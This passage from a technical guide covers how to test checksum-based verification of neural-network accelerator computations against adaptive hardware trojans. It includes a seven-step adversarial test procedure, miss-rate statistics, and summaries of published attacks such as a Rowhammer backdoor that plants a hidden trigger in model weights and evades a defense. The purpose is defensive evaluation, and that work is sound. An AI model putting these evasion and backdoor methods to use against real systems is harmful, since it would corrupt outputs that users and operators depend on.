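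Sampling suits training better, because one bad step usually does less damage than one bad answer. *GOAT* (2020) lets a GPU train while an enclave checks its work asynchronously. For VGG networks, randomized checks of the matrix products made verification up to twice as fast as recomputing them. The design also clips each update to limit how far one corrupted step can move the weights. If the enclave finds an error late, the operator can return to the last checked weights and lose only the work done since. An AI agent's payment may be impossible to reverse, so the check has to finish before the payment is sent, even if the chip sits idle meanwhile.

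## Testing a check against an attacker who adapts

Engineers usually evaluate a checksum scheme by fault injection. They flip random bits in running hardware, or in a simulation of it, and report what share of the flips the check detects. This helps predict how well the check will detect accidental faults. To learn how well it will detect errors caused by a trojan, the tester has to use knowledge of the scheme to choose which errors to inject.

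### What random bit flips measure

In a typical bit-flip test, Titopoulos and colleagues ran their checker 10,000 times, each time flipping one random bit in the accelerator or the checker during the first attention layer of a language model. They assumed the inputs arrived from memory without errors. Across four models, the checker detected 96.9 to 98.9 percent of the flips. Another 0.6 to 2.7 percent hit the checker itself and made it reject a correct result, and 0.3 to 0.5 percent went undetected.

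These figures are useful for assessing random flips in registers, but they don't cover errors chosen by an attacker. The researchers note that a fault could escape detection by corrupting both the product and the checksum so that the two errors cancel. They never observed such a case, but a trojan's designer can produce one deliberately.

This kind of score can even favor the weaker check. Suppose the arithmetic uses whole numbers and each test puts one wrong entry in the product. Published row and column sums catch it every time. A secret check vector of 0s and 1s misses it half the time, when the wrong entry gets a weight of 0. The published sums therefore score higher, even though an attacker can evade them every time and can evade the secret vector at most half the time.

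Even for accidental faults, a check's measured success rate depends on how the tester injects them. Napolean and colleagues built a program that finds and repairs wrong entries after a multiplication. When they wrote wrong values into the finished product, the program repaired every one. They then corrupted running totals inside the GPU partway through the multiplication, which often produced errors only 2 to 9 percent as large as a typical entry. With settings meant for errors of typical size, the program repaired only 55 percent of these. After they adjusted the settings for smaller errors, it repaired 158 of 160 in new tests.

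Real defects may differ from both kinds of injected fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the study of faulty machines that Khosla cited, gives three possible reasons checksums mostly failed there. The errors may have been too small for the tolerance, the extra checking may have lowered the load on the chips, making faults rarer, or the faults may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. A test that only writes errors into finished matrix products cannot reveal the last two.

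### A test procedure

Before testing any attack, the tester should inject an ordinary error and confirm that the check flags it. The rest of the procedure has seven steps.

1. Write down what the attacker knows, can change and can observe. Assume that they know everything except a short list of named secrets. What they can change depends on who made each part. What they can observe may include timing, error messages and logs as well as the alarm.

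2. Compute the errors that the check cannot see, as described earlier for linear checks, and inject them. Against published row and column sums, the four balanced tens should pass every time. Against a secret vector, they should pass about as often as the theory predicts. Also try errors that exploit the arithmetic, such as adding 2³¹ to a 32-bit integer or the prime to an entry. If the check has a tolerance, inject errors of increasing size and record how often each size passes.

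3. Change the data and the checksums together. In the running example, change the 19 to 29 and raise the three related sums by 10. If this passes, the check relies on sums that the trojan can alter.

4. Change an input before the chip computes its sums, and change an output after the check. Follow the result to the next layer or the user. If the wrong number gets used, count the test as a failure even if the alarm went off.

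5. Replay an old result. Save a product with its checksums and return it for a new input. Published sums accept it because the old product still matches its own sums. A masked tag should reject it, but only if the mask is new. In the earlier example, the old product came with the row (384, 446). If the checker still uses the mask (7, 11), it subtracts (112, 130), gets (272, 316) and accepts the old product, whatever the new A is.

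6. Let a program make repeated attempts and choose each one using the earlier responses. Shrink the secret so that the test finishes quickly. With two weights modulo 251, the program should need about 126 attempts on average. If it regularly needs far fewer, the system is revealing more than whether each result passed. Also record how the system responds to repeated rejections.

7. Disclose one secret to the simulated attacker and repeat the earlier steps. Then do the same for each of the other secrets.

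The last step shows which secrets the check depends on. If disclosing a secret lets wrong results pass, the designer has to explain what keeps that secret from the trojan. If disclosing it changes nothing, either the check doesn't need the secret or the simulated attack failed to use it.

| Secret disclosed | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Stored vector s | The attacker can always choose an error that passes |
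| Stored product Ws | The same, if the attacker can solve for s |
| Vector s, drawn and disclosed after the result is frozen | No change |
| Weights w or mask r of a masked tag, while in use | The attacker can always choose an error that passes |
| Seed of the random number generator | The attacker can predict every vector, including one drawn late |

The experiment in which Rahaman and colleagues gave an attacker the key to SANAI's decoder was a test of this kind. Without protection, 26 chosen bit flips raised the small language model's perplexity from 17.65 to 11,935. When the decoder grouped the weights in a publicly known way, an attacker needed about 600 errors to do similar damage. With 650 errors, the perplexity depended on what the attacker knew:

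| How the decoder groups the weights | Perplexity after 650 errors |
|---|---|
| Publicly known grouping | 37,635 |
| Secret grouping, attacker lacks the key | 17.65 |
| Secret grouping, attacker has the key | 1,170 |

The public code makes an attack harder, but only the secret grouping stopped the damage completely. Li and colleagues never tested RADAR with the key disclosed, so their results don't show how much protection would remain if the key leaked.

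### Why tests cannot confirm very small miss rates

Suppose a check misses a certain error with probability p. The chance of no misses in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, so N trials without a miss give a 95 percent upper confidence bound on p of about 3/N. Bal and colleagues detected all 1,000 of their random errors, which bounds the miss rate at about 0.3 percent for errors of that kind.

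Li and colleagues ran a million rounds with ten random flips each on a layer of 512 weights. For groups of 16 weights, they report a miss rate of one in a million, or a single miss. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000.

To confirm a miss rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, a tester would need about 3.3 trillion trials without a miss. In the estimate for one layer, sending each result to a separate checker took 262 microseconds, so this many trials would take 27 years. Even then, the result would cover only the errors the tester tried, and an attacker might choose a different one.

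A figure like 2⁻⁴⁰ therefore has to come from a proof that covers every possible error. Testing is still necessary because the proof makes assumptions about the hardware, and each of them can fail:

- Secrecy: look for the check vector in memory, logs and crash reports that the suspect chip can read.
- Freshness: record the random vectors from many restarts and many copies of the checker, and look for repeats.
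- Input binding: change one byte of A or B after the checker has recorded it, and confirm that the check fails.
- Release control: delay the checker or disconnect its alarm, and confirm that no result leaves the system.

A tester can also run the same code with a secret small enough that the check sometimes misses an error. With one vector modulo 251, the running example's error should pass about 3,984 times in a million trials, with a standard deviation of about 63. If it passes 10,000 times, something is wrong with the random numbers or the arithmetic. This test checks a prediction of the proof, but it can miss defects that appear only at full size, such as overflow.

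### Published attacks by people who knew the defense

*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) measures how much an attacker gains by knowing the defense. The attack changes a network's weights in memory so that a hidden trigger makes the network choose the attacker's answer. It succeeded 91 percent of the time against an undefended network. The researchers then tested it against weight reconstruction, a defense that limits the damage from changed weights but is not a checksum. The attack succeeded 33 percent of the time when they planned it without considering the defense, and 94 percent of the time when they took the defense into account.

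The same paper argues that an attacker could also adapt to evade RADAR, but it reports no success rate for such an attack. It estimates that extending RADAR to protect every bit of the weights would slow one small network by about 40 percent, far more than the overhead Li and colleagues measured. RADAR's overhead is therefore low partly because it protects only the bits that do the most damage when flipped.

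*Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) describes an attack on the program that runs a network. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, so a defense that verifies only the weights cannot detect it. The paper also warns that if a developer compiles the verification code into the same program, an attacker may target that code too. It bases these claims on how such defenses work and does not report tests against each of them.

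None of these attacks targets the row and column sums of a matrix product, which the balanced errors already defeat.

### Reading a claim about a check

Reported percentages can measure different things. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a chip design for satellites that repeats computations instead of using checksums, had a failure rate of 0.20 to 0.25 percent in tests with 100,000 random faults each. Many random faults do no harm even on an unprotected chip. The paper says redundancy removed about 96 percent of the problematic cases, which implies that the unprotected version failed only about 5 or 6 percent of the time. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), "fault coverage" means the share of lost accuracy that the protection recovers. A system could score well on this measure while letting through many wrong results that rarely affect average accuracy, including the few that an attacker cares about.

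A check's detection rate also depends on how the tester chose the errors. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) reports that its check detected more than 98 percent of errors at every fault rate tested. Raising the rate of random faults makes the test harsher, but it doesn't simulate an attacker. The design by Bal and colleagues compares only column sums, so it misses errors of +10 and −10 in the same column, even though they wrote that "ABFT guarantees 100% error detection for integers".

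A buyer should ask a vendor for the list from the first step of the procedure, and for the test results with each secret disclosed. If the vendor quotes a very low miss rate, the buyer should ask for the proof, its assumptions and the number of attempts it allows. If the check has a tolerance, the buyer also needs to know the largest error that can pass. The vendor should demonstrate what happens after an alarm.

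Some papers report separate results for uninformed and informed attacks. An uninformed result, like the TPAD detection rates quoted earlier, applies to a trojan whose designer didn't adapt it to the check. If the designer did adapt it, only the informed result is relevant, and if the paper gives none, the detection rate for that trojan is unknown. A large gap between the two results means the protection depends heavily on what the attacker doesn't know.

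An informed attack can still be a weak test if the researchers restrict it too much. Rahaman and colleagues let an adaptive attacker flip 1.17 million bits in an 8-billion-parameter model, and their decoder restored the model's original performance. But this attacker could flip only sign bits, and the code corrects any number of those in the layers it protects. The attackers who raised the perplexity of the smaller model could also change other bits.
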